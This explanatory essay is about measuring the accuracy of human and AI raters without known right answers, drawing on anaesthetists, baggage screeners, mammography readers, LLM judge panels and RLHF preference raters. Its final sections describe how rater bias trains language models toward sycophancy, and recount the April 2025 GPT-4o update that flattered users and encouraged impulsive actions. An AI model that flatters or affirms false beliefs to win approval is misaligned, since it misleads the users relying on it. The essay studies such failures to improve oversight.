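People's forecasts are becoming less independent of AI. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. To find out what its people add to an AI's forecasts, an organisation should record each person's forecast before they see the AI's, then the AI's forecast, and then the person's final forecast. It can calculate a Brier score for all three once the outcome is known.

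## Anaesthetists' ratings when nobody knows the right answer

Many judgments, unlike forecasts, are never followed by an outcome that shows whether they were right. Before an operation, an anaesthetist grades how fit the patient is. A patient who comes through surgery well may still have been given the wrong grade, so an analyst can only compare the grades that different people give the same patient. These vary a lot. In *Inter-rater variability for the American Society of Anesthesiologists classification*, 1,283 anaesthetists and surgeons from 55 countries graded the patients in eight written cases. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, ranged from 0.26 to 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

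### What agreement measures

Cohen's kappa compares how often two raters agree (Pₒ) with how often they would agree if each handed out the same number of each verdict at random (Pₑ):

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 AI outputs. Both approve 94, and each flags 3 that the other approves, so they agree on 94%. Each approves 97%, so by chance they would both approve 0.97² = 94.09% and both flag 0.03² = 0.09%. Adding these gives a Pₑ of 94.18%. Kappa is −0.0018/0.0582, or about −0.03, which means the reviewers agree slightly less often than two people flagging three outputs each at random would.

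Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which is calculated from everyone's pooled verdicts. It is also about −0.03 here. Alpha works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with scales on which confusing grades 1 and 4 is worse than confusing 1 and 2.

Reviewers with a kappa near zero can still be useful. If all six flagged items are faulty and no others are, each reviewer has caught half the faults without a false alarm. Two reviewers who miss exactly the same faults, however, have a perfect kappa of 1. One of the two must be wrong about each of the six disputed items, so they have made at least six errors between them, but their agreement on the other 94 doesn't limit the total, because both could be wrong about all of those.

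Kappa also depends on how common faults are, as Walter and Irwig (1988) point out in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*. In the table, both reviewers always have a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and they make errors independently.

| Share of items that are bad | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 0.58 |
| 5% | 89% | 0.33 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.10 |

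The reviewers are equally good in every row, but a manager who looked only at kappa would think they were getting worse. For very rare problems, kappa can be impossible to calculate. This happened in *An interrater reliability analysis of preoperative mortality risk calculators*, because the anaesthetists agreed so completely about rare conditions such as dementia.

### Estimating each rater's errors

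*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing any right answers. In its example, five anaesthetists read the same forms on 45 patients and graded each patient from 1 to 4. The first anaesthetist graded the patients three times, several weeks apart, and gave 13 of them at least two different grades.

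Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, set out the model and refit it to the same data. It has three parts:

- Each patient has one true grade, which nobody sees. A share πₖ of patients has true grade k.
- Each rater j has an error table. Its entry θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that the rater gives grade l to a patient whose true grade is k.
- Once the true grade is fixed, one rater's error says nothing about whether another rater errs on the same patient.

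The probability of seeing a particular set of grades for one patient is then

Σₖ πₖ × Πⱼ θⱼ(k, grade given by j)

Some judgments, including many preference labels, may have no true grade, in which case the hidden class is just the answer the group tends to give.

If the analyst knew the true grades, counting would give the error tables. If the analyst knew the error tables, Bayes' rule would give the probable true grades. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm goes back and forth between the two:

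1. Start with a guess about each item, such as the share of raters who chose each grade.
2. Treat these guesses as weights, and calculate how common each grade is and how often each rater errs.
3. Use the results to recalculate the probable grade of every item, which gives more reliable raters more influence.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Here is one round for ten items that reviewers A, B and C either flagged as bad or passed.

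| Number of items | Who flagged them | Probability of being bad, at the start | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Nobody | 0% | 0.2% |
| 2 | A, B and C | 100% | 99.6% |
| 2 | A and B | 67% | 95% |
| 1 | C | 33% | 3% |

At the start, the expected number of bad items is 2 × 1 + 2 × ⅔ + ⅓ = 3⅔. The items A flagged contribute 3⅓ of this, so A's estimated hit rate is 3⅓ ÷ 3⅔ = 91%. B's is the same, and C's is 2⅓ ÷ 3⅔ = 64%. All three have an estimated false-alarm rate of about 11%.

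The probability that an item is bad, A and B flag it, and C passes it is 0.367 × 0.909 × 0.909 × 0.364 = 0.110. The probability that an item is sound and gets the same verdicts is 0.633 × 0.105 × 0.105 × 0.895 = 0.006. An item with these verdicts is therefore bad with probability 0.110 / 0.116, or 95%. Further rounds move towards a solution in which A and B never err, while C catches two of the four bad items and raises one false alarm among the six sound ones.

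Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure". It can still converge to a solution that is not the best, so running it from several starting points is sensible.

### What the error tables reveal

An error table shows whether a rater tends to grade too high or too low. In the refit by Pullin and colleagues, the second anaesthetist's grades differed from the most probable true grades for 14 patients, and 13 of those grades were too high. The fifth anaesthetist's grades differed for nine patients, with five too high and four too low. The second anaesthetist would get a lower agreement score, but that score would not show the tendency to grade too high, which somebody could point out and correct.

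The tables can also show whether a rater's threshold is high or low. In another data set that Pullin and colleagues use, five dentists checked X-rays of teeth for decay. Four of them were very accurate on healthy teeth and less so on decayed ones, while the fifth did better on decayed teeth than on healthy ones. For 789 teeth, only the fifth dentist reported decay.

Readers can agree with each other often and still miss many cases. Walter and Irwig applied the model to three doctors who read chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. Every pair of readers agreed on at least 93% of the men. Using the model, Walter and Irwig estimated that the readers missed 24%, 36% and 25% of the cases. Taking the majority verdict as the truth gives lower figures, about 15%, 25% and 16%, because a man whose thickening only one reader spots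 then counts as healthy. The model's estimates have standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, so they do not firmly establish that the second reader missed the most cases.

With few items, the inferred truth can also be unreliable. The 1979 estimates and the refit disagree about the true grade of 4 of the 45 patients. For one patient, who received five 3s and two 4s, the original solution gave a true grade of 4, while the refit gives a 98% probability of 3. The original method searches for the single best set of tables and often finds error rates of exactly 0 or 1. Pullin and colleagues instead average over all the tables that fit the data reasonably well, which they recommend because the single best fit is overconfident.

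### When the truth can be recovered

For yes-or-no verdicts, the model has two unknown error rates per rater, plus the unknown share of bad items. The data provide one fewer independent number than there are possible combinations of verdicts. With two raters, there are therefore five unknowns and only three numbers to estimate them from, while with three raters there are seven of each. Walter and Irwig show that at least three raters are needed for any number of grades.

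The analyst must also assume that the raters are better than chance at telling bad items from sound ones. If the labels "bad" and "sound" were swapped, a rater who flags 80% of bad items and 5% of sound ones would become one who flags 5% of bad items and 80% of sound ones. The verdicts would be the same in both cases, so the analyst couldn't use them to tell which labelling is right.

The hardest condition to meet is that raters' errors are independent given the truth, because some patients are borderline and mislead everyone. Walter and Irwig add that clinicians with similar training are likely to misjudge the same patients in similar ways.

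If C was right about all ten items, A and B share a bias that led them to flag the same two sound items and miss the same bad one.

| | Estimated hit rate | Real hit rate | Estimated false-alarm rate | Real false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100% | 67% | 0% | 29% |
| C | 50% | 100% | 17% | 0% |

The algorithm rates the two biased reviewers as perfect and the only accurate one as the weakest. Ten thousand items in the same proportions would produce the same ratings. Checking the model's fit would not reveal the error either, because the wrong solution reproduces these verdicts exactly. Walter and Irwig recognised that the second reader in their own data may have looked less accurate only because the other two made the same mistakes.

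The anaesthetists' data contain a milder case. The first anaesthetist gave one patient a 2 on all three occasions, and the other four gave 3, 3, 4 and 3. The model counts the three repeated readings as if they came from three people. The refit makes 2 the most probable grade, although four of the five anaesthetists graded the patient higher.

A fourth rater allows a partial check of the model's assumptions, because there are then 15 numbers from which to estimate nine unknowns. If the model cannot reproduce the verdicts, at least one assumption is wrong. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns that passing such a check does not establish independence. If all four raters always miss one kind of fault, their verdicts will not reveal it.

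Using two groups of cases can also make up for a shortage of raters. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two tests are enough if both are used in two populations where the condition is not equally common. Each population supplies three numbers, and the resulting six are enough to solve for the six unknowns, which are two error rates for each test and the share of each population that has the condition. An organisation could have the same two reviewers check outputs from an old AI system and from a new one that errs less often.

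This works only if the reviewers are equally accurate with both systems, and the new system's mistakes may be subtler. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates can depend on which records of agents' actions it reads, so rates measured on one agent can't be assumed to hold for another. The reviewers' errors must also still be independent. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients* defends that assumption on the grounds that its three typhoid tests detect different targets, but two of them detect antibodies, so the same misleading antibodies might make both tests wrong. Organisations can apply the same reasoning to reviewers by giving them different evidence, for instance by asking one to read a program and another to run it.

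### Asking raters what others will say

Asking each rater to predict how the others will answer can sometimes identify the correct answer even when only a minority gives it. Suppose 100 reviewers judge whether an AI has invented a citation. Forty recognise that it has, and know from experience that many colleagues won't notice, so they predict that 40% will flag it. The other 60 see nothing wrong and predict that 10% will. The average prediction is 22%, but 40% actually answer "invented". Because that answer is more common than predicted, the method selects it as the "surprisingly popular" answer, over the majority's.

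Dražen Prelec, who works on decision-making at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had earlier used the same idea to reward honest answers. His Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, gives each rater

log(actual share choosing your answer / typical predicted share) + Σ actual share × log(your predicted share / actual share)

The typical prediction is a geometric mean, and the sum runs over all possible answers. In the example, the first term is +0.83 for those who flagged the citation and −0.24 for those who didn't. The second term rewards accurate predictions, so it is 0 for the first group, whose predictions were exactly right, and −0.31 for the second. Reciprocal scoring, by contrast, penalises dissenters even when they are right.

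In 2017, Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy tested the surprisingly popular answer on questions about American state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Choosing that answer led to fewer errors overall than majority voting. Researchers could look up or establish the right answers to these questions, but they cannot do so for most of the judgments the method is meant to help with.

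The method depends on people who are right also being better at predicting how others will answer. Suppose 30 of 100 reviewers wrongly flag a sound citation because of a misconception. If those 30 expect 30% of reviewers to flag it and the other 70 expect 10%, the average prediction is 16%. The actual share is higher, so the method selects the wrong answer. It also can't help when nobody notices a fault, and it needs many raters for each item, since three people can only produce shares of 0, 33, 67 or 100%. The truth serum also assumes that raters start from shared beliefs about the world, treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's, and do not collude.

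### Panels of people and AI systems

Researchers now often add an AI system to a panel of human raters. In *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), two people and a language model labelled the skills mentioned in job advertisements, and the majority verdict became the "ground truth". The model's vote mattered only when the two people disagreed, so it decided the cases that people found hard. If an organisation used this method to check the people who oversee that same AI, it would be using the AI as the standard for their most difficult decisions.

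*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the Dawid–Skene model with only two raters, both of them AI systems. Ratings from two raters in one population are not enough to determine the answer, so the result relies on the 400 human labels the researchers used to start the algorithm and on their built-in assumption that the raters are usually right.

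The case for treating an AI as another rater is that it behaves like a human rater. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared labels without assuming that the human ones were correct. Language models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and crowdworkers agreed with people less often. This supports using an AI in place of crowdworkers, but it doesn't show that the labels are right or that a second AI would add much.

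Several AI systems together add surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The standard was the majority verdict of 100 people on each of 1,000 items. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is approximately

k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

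The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. By this formula, an unlimited number of such models would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

The majority vote of the panel's nine models was right on 72.0% of items. If the models had been just as accurate individually but had erred independently, the majority would have been right on about 94%. The Dawid–Skene method did slightly worse than the majority on this data set, at 70.7%, and slightly better on another of the four. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Choosing models from different developers hardly helped, and asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

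People did better on the same measure, with ten human labels equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. This comparison somewhat favours people because the standard is itself a human majority. Kohli also drew the human labels from the pooled answers, so the estimate does not account for habits that one person repeats across items.

The same correlation can cause a panel to overrule a person who is right. For example, suppose five AI judges are each right 80% of the time, a human is right 90% of the time, and good and bad items are equally common. All five AIs flag an item and the human passes it. If the six err independently, the odds that the item is bad are 4⁵ / 9, or about 114 to 1, which is a probability of 99%. If the five AIs always give the same verdict, they amount to one judge. The odds are then 4 to 9, a probability of 31%, so the human is probably right.

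Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that adding judges does not always fix this. In one of their theoretical cases, every judge is better than chance, but sometimes they all give the same wrong answer. A method that assumes independence treats their agreement as strong evidence and keeps making errors no matter how many judges are added, while one that accounts correctly for the dependence between judges makes almost none. Their own method, which estimates the dependence, did better than the usual ones on three practical tasks. But an analyst without the right answers must still assume a particular form of dependence, and the verdicts alone may not show whether that form is correct.

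Asking one language model repeatedly has the same weakness as the first anaesthetist's three readings. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found strong correlations between a model's repeated answers about the same item under every condition it examined. With these correlations, the ordinary statistical model was overconfident and biased.

People and AI systems seem to err in different ways, which is a reason to combine them. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) found that human labellers' answers to subjective questions were correlated in ways that no language model reproduced. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) report in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* that groups combining people and AI systems diagnosed written medical cases most accurately. The benefit disappears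 if the human raters quietly copy their answers from an AI.

An analyst who won't assume independence can still calculate limits on the share of bad items. If a reviewer flags 20% of items and outside evidence shows that at most 10% of the reviewer's verdicts are wrong, between 10% and 30% of the items are bad. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) develops limits of this kind for panels of AI systems whose errors may depend on each other in any way. The method gives only a range, and the outside evidence has to come from items whose right answers somebody knows.

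A and B disagreed with C about only three of the ten items, so thoroughly investigating those three would show which side was right. To find errors that all three reviewers share, someone would also have to investigate a random sample of the items on which they agreed.

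## Airport baggage screeners tested with planted threats

Airports test baggage screeners with planted threats because real ones are too rare to show how well screeners detect them. A screener looks at an X-ray image of each bag and either lets the bag through or sends it to be searched by hand. Software called threat image projection (TIP) inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into about 1–4% of the images of real bags, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023). If the screener reports the threat, the software immediately shows that it was fictional. The software also records each screener's hits and misses.

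TIP measures only the hit rate. An airport can estimate the false-alarm rate from ordinary screening by counting how often a screener rejects a bag and the hand search finds nothing.

Regulators use the scores to decide who needs retraining. At many European airports, screeners below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass an image test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) requires managers to check scores every month and retrain anyone below a secret target. In 2016, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found large gaps in these records. Nearly 14% of airports reported no TIP results in fiscal year 2013, and TSA had switched the software off on some new machines because of compatibility problems.

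Screeners at the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied caught 88% of planted threats on average. Buser found marked differences between individual screeners, but measuring those differences with a reliability of 0.7 took about 100 planted threats per screener. A reliability of 0.7 means that two such sets of results for the same people would have a correlation of roughly 0.7.

### Time on shift

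In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how long radar operators could keep watch. He had people follow a pointer that moved around a blank dial in equal steps and occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed more of these jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

European rules let screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, after which they must take a ten-minute break or rotate to another job, such as checking passengers at the metal detector. Buser believes that the limit comes from laboratory research like Mackworth's rather than studies of baggage screening. Mackworth's subjects had to notice a pointer's momentary jump, whereas an X-ray image can stay on the screen until the screener decides.

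Buser and colleagues tested the limit with two groups of screeners who did an hour of simulated screening. One group took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes and the other worked straight through. Both groups maintained their performance and the breaks made no difference, though longer work may have caused more distress. In a four-month study at a European airport, screeners worked for up to an hour at a time. Their hit rate fell during a session only when they were inspecting many images per minute. They became faster and rejected fewer bags as the session went on. Buser concludes that time on task changes the threshold more than sensitivity, and that airports could consider sessions of 30–40 minutes.

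The field result is uncertain because session lengths varied, and the screeners still working after 50 minutes may have been those who coped best. It still suggests that an organisation should limit how many items its reviewers handle per minute as well as how long they work.

### When threats are rare

Capable people also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

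False alarms usually fall at the same time, which suggests a change of threshold. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives average results for 141 people, which can be used to calculate approximate values of d′ and c.

| Images with a target | Targets found | False alarms | Sensitivity d′ | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58% | 2% | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 40% | 0.4% | 2.4 | 1.5 |

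People found a far smaller share of the targets at 10% prevalence, but they were about as good at telling which images contained one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, found the same pattern across 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the threshold for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity did not change reliably. The true rise is probably smaller, because larger studies found smaller shifts. Professionals were no less prone to the effect than novices.

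Some of this strictness is sensible. Under the earlier formula for β, cutting the share of bad items from 50% to 1% makes the ideal β 99 times as high if the stakes stay the same. But missing a bomb does far more harm than searching a harmless bag, so an airport needs a much looser threshold than one that minimises the number of errors.

Measuring sensitivity correctly takes some care here. The usual d′ assumes that feelings of suspicion vary as much across harmless bags as across dangerous ones. Buser reports that they vary more across dangerous bags, and recommends another measure:

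dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the spread for harmless bags divided by the spread for dangerous ones, about 0.6 in several studies. Suppose a screener who catches 90% of threats and rejects 10% of harmless bags becomes more reluctant to reject bags, and now catches 74% and rejects 1%. The usual d′ rises from 2.6 to 3.0, as if the screener had improved, while dₐ stays at 2.5. An airport that relied on d′ could therefore overlook a loss of sensitivity if its screeners also became more reluctant to reject bags.

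Threshold changes may not explain every miss. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most missed rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, telling people to be more suspicious will not prevent many of these misses.

The effect also occurs in hospitals. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes a study in which radiologists read 100 mammograms in a laboratory, half of them showing cancer. The researchers also slipped the same cases into a hospital's normal work over many months, with the radiologists' consent. In normal work the radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers, more than twice the laboratory rate, and raised somewhat fewer false alarms. Cancer was rarer in normal work, but the radiologists may also have read more carefully in the laboratory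 because they knew they were being tested.

### What raises detection

Researchers have tried many remedies, and most have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Making people wait before answering did not eliminate the effect, nor did showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results.

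Short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback after each image, work better. Wolfe and colleagues found that such a burst made people more willing to report targets, and that the effect lasted into later stretches with few targets and no feedback. They then tried it on newly trained airport screeners, who worked through five sets of images, with threats common only in the fourth. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the screeners detected more threats in that set and that the improvement carried over to the fifth.

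Becker and colleagues instead scattered the extra targets through the work, as TIP does. Students searched 250 images for the letter T among Ls, and 10% of the images contained a T. Adding 50 images that all contained a T, each followed by feedback, raised the hit rate on the original 250. Scattering the targets worked about as well as showing them in a single burst, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

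In a second experiment, people looked for both Ts and Os. When all the planted targets were Ts, they found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment helped to explain this. People inspected about as many items as before, but looked first at those that resembled the target planted most often. An organisation that plants only one kind of AI error may therefore improve its reviewers' detection of just that kind.

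The gain at airports may also be smaller than in these experiments. Becker's 50 extra images raised the share of images with a target from 10% to 25%, whereas TIP adds threats to only a few percent of bags. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people read each mammogram.

Feedback can make the prevalence effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found larger threshold shifts in studies where participants learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback is confirmation that there was nothing to find. TIP avoids this problem because its feedback is about planted threats. Becker's fourth experiment suggests that planted targets help mainly by making targets seem more common, not through the feedback.

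There is little evidence on whether retraining screeners works. GAO found that TSA did not measure how its training affected the agency's results. A rise in a screener's score after retraining would be weak evidence that it worked, because low scores tend to rise on the next test anyway (regression to the mean). TSA could test retraining by giving it to a random half of the screeners who score just below the target and comparing the two halves.

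A different kind of training may help with threats that nobody thought to plant. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* taught novices to recognise 14 categories of harmless objects so they could look for anything that did not belong. Their sensitivity improved in a simulated baggage task, but the experiments did not involve professional screeners at work.

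### Test sets for mammography readers

British breast screening tests its mammogram readers on known cases separately from their normal work. Every reader must take part in a scheme called PERFORMS, which gives them 60 cases twice a year. The sets contain many more cancers than normal work does, along with healthy and benign cases, so they measure false alarms as well as hits. The right answers don't depend on the readers' own judgments, because the organisers mark each cancer using the pathology report from the biopsy (*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*).

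The scheme exists because real results accumulate slowly. In rich countries, screening finds roughly 8–15 cancers per 1,000 women, and *Look how far we have come* estimates that classifying a reader by auditing their normal work can take several years.

The test scores reflect performance in practice, but how closely is less clear. *The relationship between breast screening readers’ real-life performance and their associated performance* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2018) mentions an earlier regional study that found a strong correlation for cancer detection. *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual’s PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores of 447 readers with three years of their real results. It sorted the readers into four groups by how many cancers they detected and how many women they recalled for more tests. Readers who did poorly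 on both measures had lower test scores than readers who detected many cancers, but the reported statistics imply that group membership explained only about 4% of the variation in scores. The true relationship may be stronger, because four broad groups are a crude measure and real results are noisy. Still, these figures give little basis for judging an individual reader by the test.

*Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* (2024) followed 41 readers who took a similar test. Those who caught more cancers on the test later had larger increases in their detection rate in real screening (correlation 0.69), but so did those with more false alarms (correlation with specificity −0.53). Both results could arise if these readers needed less evidence to flag a scan, so the results do not establish that the test improved anyone's skill.

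A test set can also target false alarms. In 2021 PERFORMS offered an optional set focused on features that need no follow-up. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening readers?*, found that 317 readers recalled fewer cases in the regular test after the optional set than in the one before it. TIP could not be used this way, since every planted item is a threat. An organisation worried about excessive flagging should also plant sound items that look suspicious.

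### Planted threats that look planted

If screeners can recognise a planted image, TIP partly measures how well they spot signs that the software inserted it. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 TIP images. The screeners judged that 24% contained visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found at least one of these problems in 34% of the images. The share was 65% for threats among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats in bags.

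These figures may overstate how often screeners notice a fake at work, because the researchers first spent an hour teaching them what to look for. When asked only whether an image looked artificial, screeners said yes for 14%. Recognizing fakes also can't explain most of the average score. Even if screeners caught every one of the 34% of images with a problem, they would still have to catch about 82% of the others to reach the overall hit rate of 88%. Individual scores could be further off than the average, since some screeners may be much better at spotting fakes.

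Planted threats also change how screeners work. They make threats more common, which probably makes screeners more willing to flag a bag. This is partly why airports plant them, but it means the score measures how well screeners detect threats when they expect planted ones. Detection could fall if the airport stopped planting them. The same applies to an organisation that plants harmful commands among those an AI agent asks people to approve. The organisation also has to make sure that no planted command runs if someone approves it.

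### Covert tests

Airports can check TIP scores against covert tests, in which people carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Buser made this comparison at a European airport and found that TIP scores can be a valid measure of how well screeners detect real threats. This is the best evidence that the scores reflect more than skill at spotting planted images.

Covert tests have a similar problem. TSA's local staff ran most of the agency's roughly 6,500 tests a year, using people such as local government employees to carry the test items. In 2015 TSA hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than in the local tests. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Staff at one small airport told GAO that they struggled to find anyone the screeners would not recognise. The gap narrowed after TSA discussed the results with local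 managers, but in 2019 GAO still recommended that TSA improve the quality of the tests.

Covert tests also check parts of screening that TIP cannot. In 2015 government inspectors went through checkpoints with inoperable handguns and simulated explosives hidden on their bodies. Those tests examined body scanners and search procedures, so they provide little evidence of how well screeners read X-ray images. A perfect TIP score would not have helped screeners catch the inspectors.

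## People who rate the answers of language models

A bias shared by the people who rate a language model's answers can affect every answer the model gives after training, whereas a baggage screener who misses a gun lets one bag through. Raters are also harder to test than screeners, because people often disagree about which of two answers is better.

### From choices to rewards

The usual way to train a model on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains, they usually link the scores to the choices with the Bradley–Terry formula:

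probability that a rater prefers A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

If two answers have the same score, raters should choose each half the time. If one scores 1 point more than the other, they should choose it 73% of the time. Developers fit the scores to the raters' choices, then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from its original behaviour.

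The formula has no separate term for bias, so any bias ends up in the scores. Suppose a user states a false belief, and one answer corrects it while the other agrees. Judging by quality alone, raters would prefer the correction by 2 to 1. But they also like agreement, which triples the odds in favour of the agreeing answer. They now prefer it by 3 to 2, and the reward model learns

r(agrees) − r(corrects) = ln(1/2) + ln(3) = −0.69 + 1.10 = 0.41

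A preference for long or confident answers also adds a constant to their scores. Hiring more raters with the same bias only makes the estimate of 0.41 more precise.

Training can then enlarge the bias, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows in an idealised model. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. If only 60% of raters' choices favour agreeing with the false belief, training multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by e^(β × 0.41), where β is how hard the developers push for reward. A language model that agreed 30% of the time before training would then agree 39% of the time with β = 1, 76% with β = 5 and 96% with β = 10. A language model that never agreed before training would not change, because training would have no agreeing answers to reinforce.

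The strength of raters' preferences also matters. If they choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds of choosing it are 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.28. The reward is then higher for correction on average, although raters slightly preferred agreement in most comparisons.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common, while on the other prompts it made sycophancy less common. These results are only indirect evidence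 about people. A reward model might score a wrong answer higher because raters liked agreement, or because it cannot distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

### Evidence that raters are biased

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) gives more direct evidence. The researchers used hidden instructions to make language models of the time answer cautiously or assertively. One group of crowdworkers scored the quality of the answers from 1 to 5, and another marked the errors in them. The researchers also checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates.

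The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. They also rated answers as less factual when they belonged to a different question, which doesn't affect whether the statements are true. The crowdworkers agreed fairly well with each other about factual errors (0.64 on a scale that corrects for chance), so an agreement check would not have revealed these biases.

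Quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness, but this is weaker evidence of bias because good answers may also sound more confident. Shapira and colleagues report that raters in a later study by Sharma and colleagues were also more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after the analysis controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters under sustained stress, for instance after labelling distressing material, may start to reward different answers. Suppose raters choose a soothing answer 50% of the time when rested and 70% when strained, and they do half their work in each state. The reward model would learn a preference of 60%, even if every rater worked independently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet tested this hypothesis, but an organisation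 could do so by giving raters some of the same comparisons early and late in their shifts, in random order.

Raters miss more errors in some styles of answer than in others, so training a model to win their approval can increase the share of wrong answers they accept.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

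OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. The user trial was a poor check because it measured approval, and the training had gone wrong by rewarding approval. The expert testers' judgement was a more independent check.

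The thumbs-up ratings came from the people who wrote the prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes models more sycophantic than independent rating does, because people who hold a mistaken belief tend to prefer answers that agree with it. The GPT-4o episode is consistent with this conjecture but does not test it, since OpenAI changed several things at once. A developer could test it by showing the same pairs of answers to the prompt's writer and to an independent rater.

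OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials look good. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) thought a full solution would require substantial changes to how developers train models.

### Evaluators who know that the model is usually right

Raters may also accept wrong answers because they know the model is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this in two experiments. They chose questions that most participants could not answer unaided, on medicine, two areas of law and Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers.

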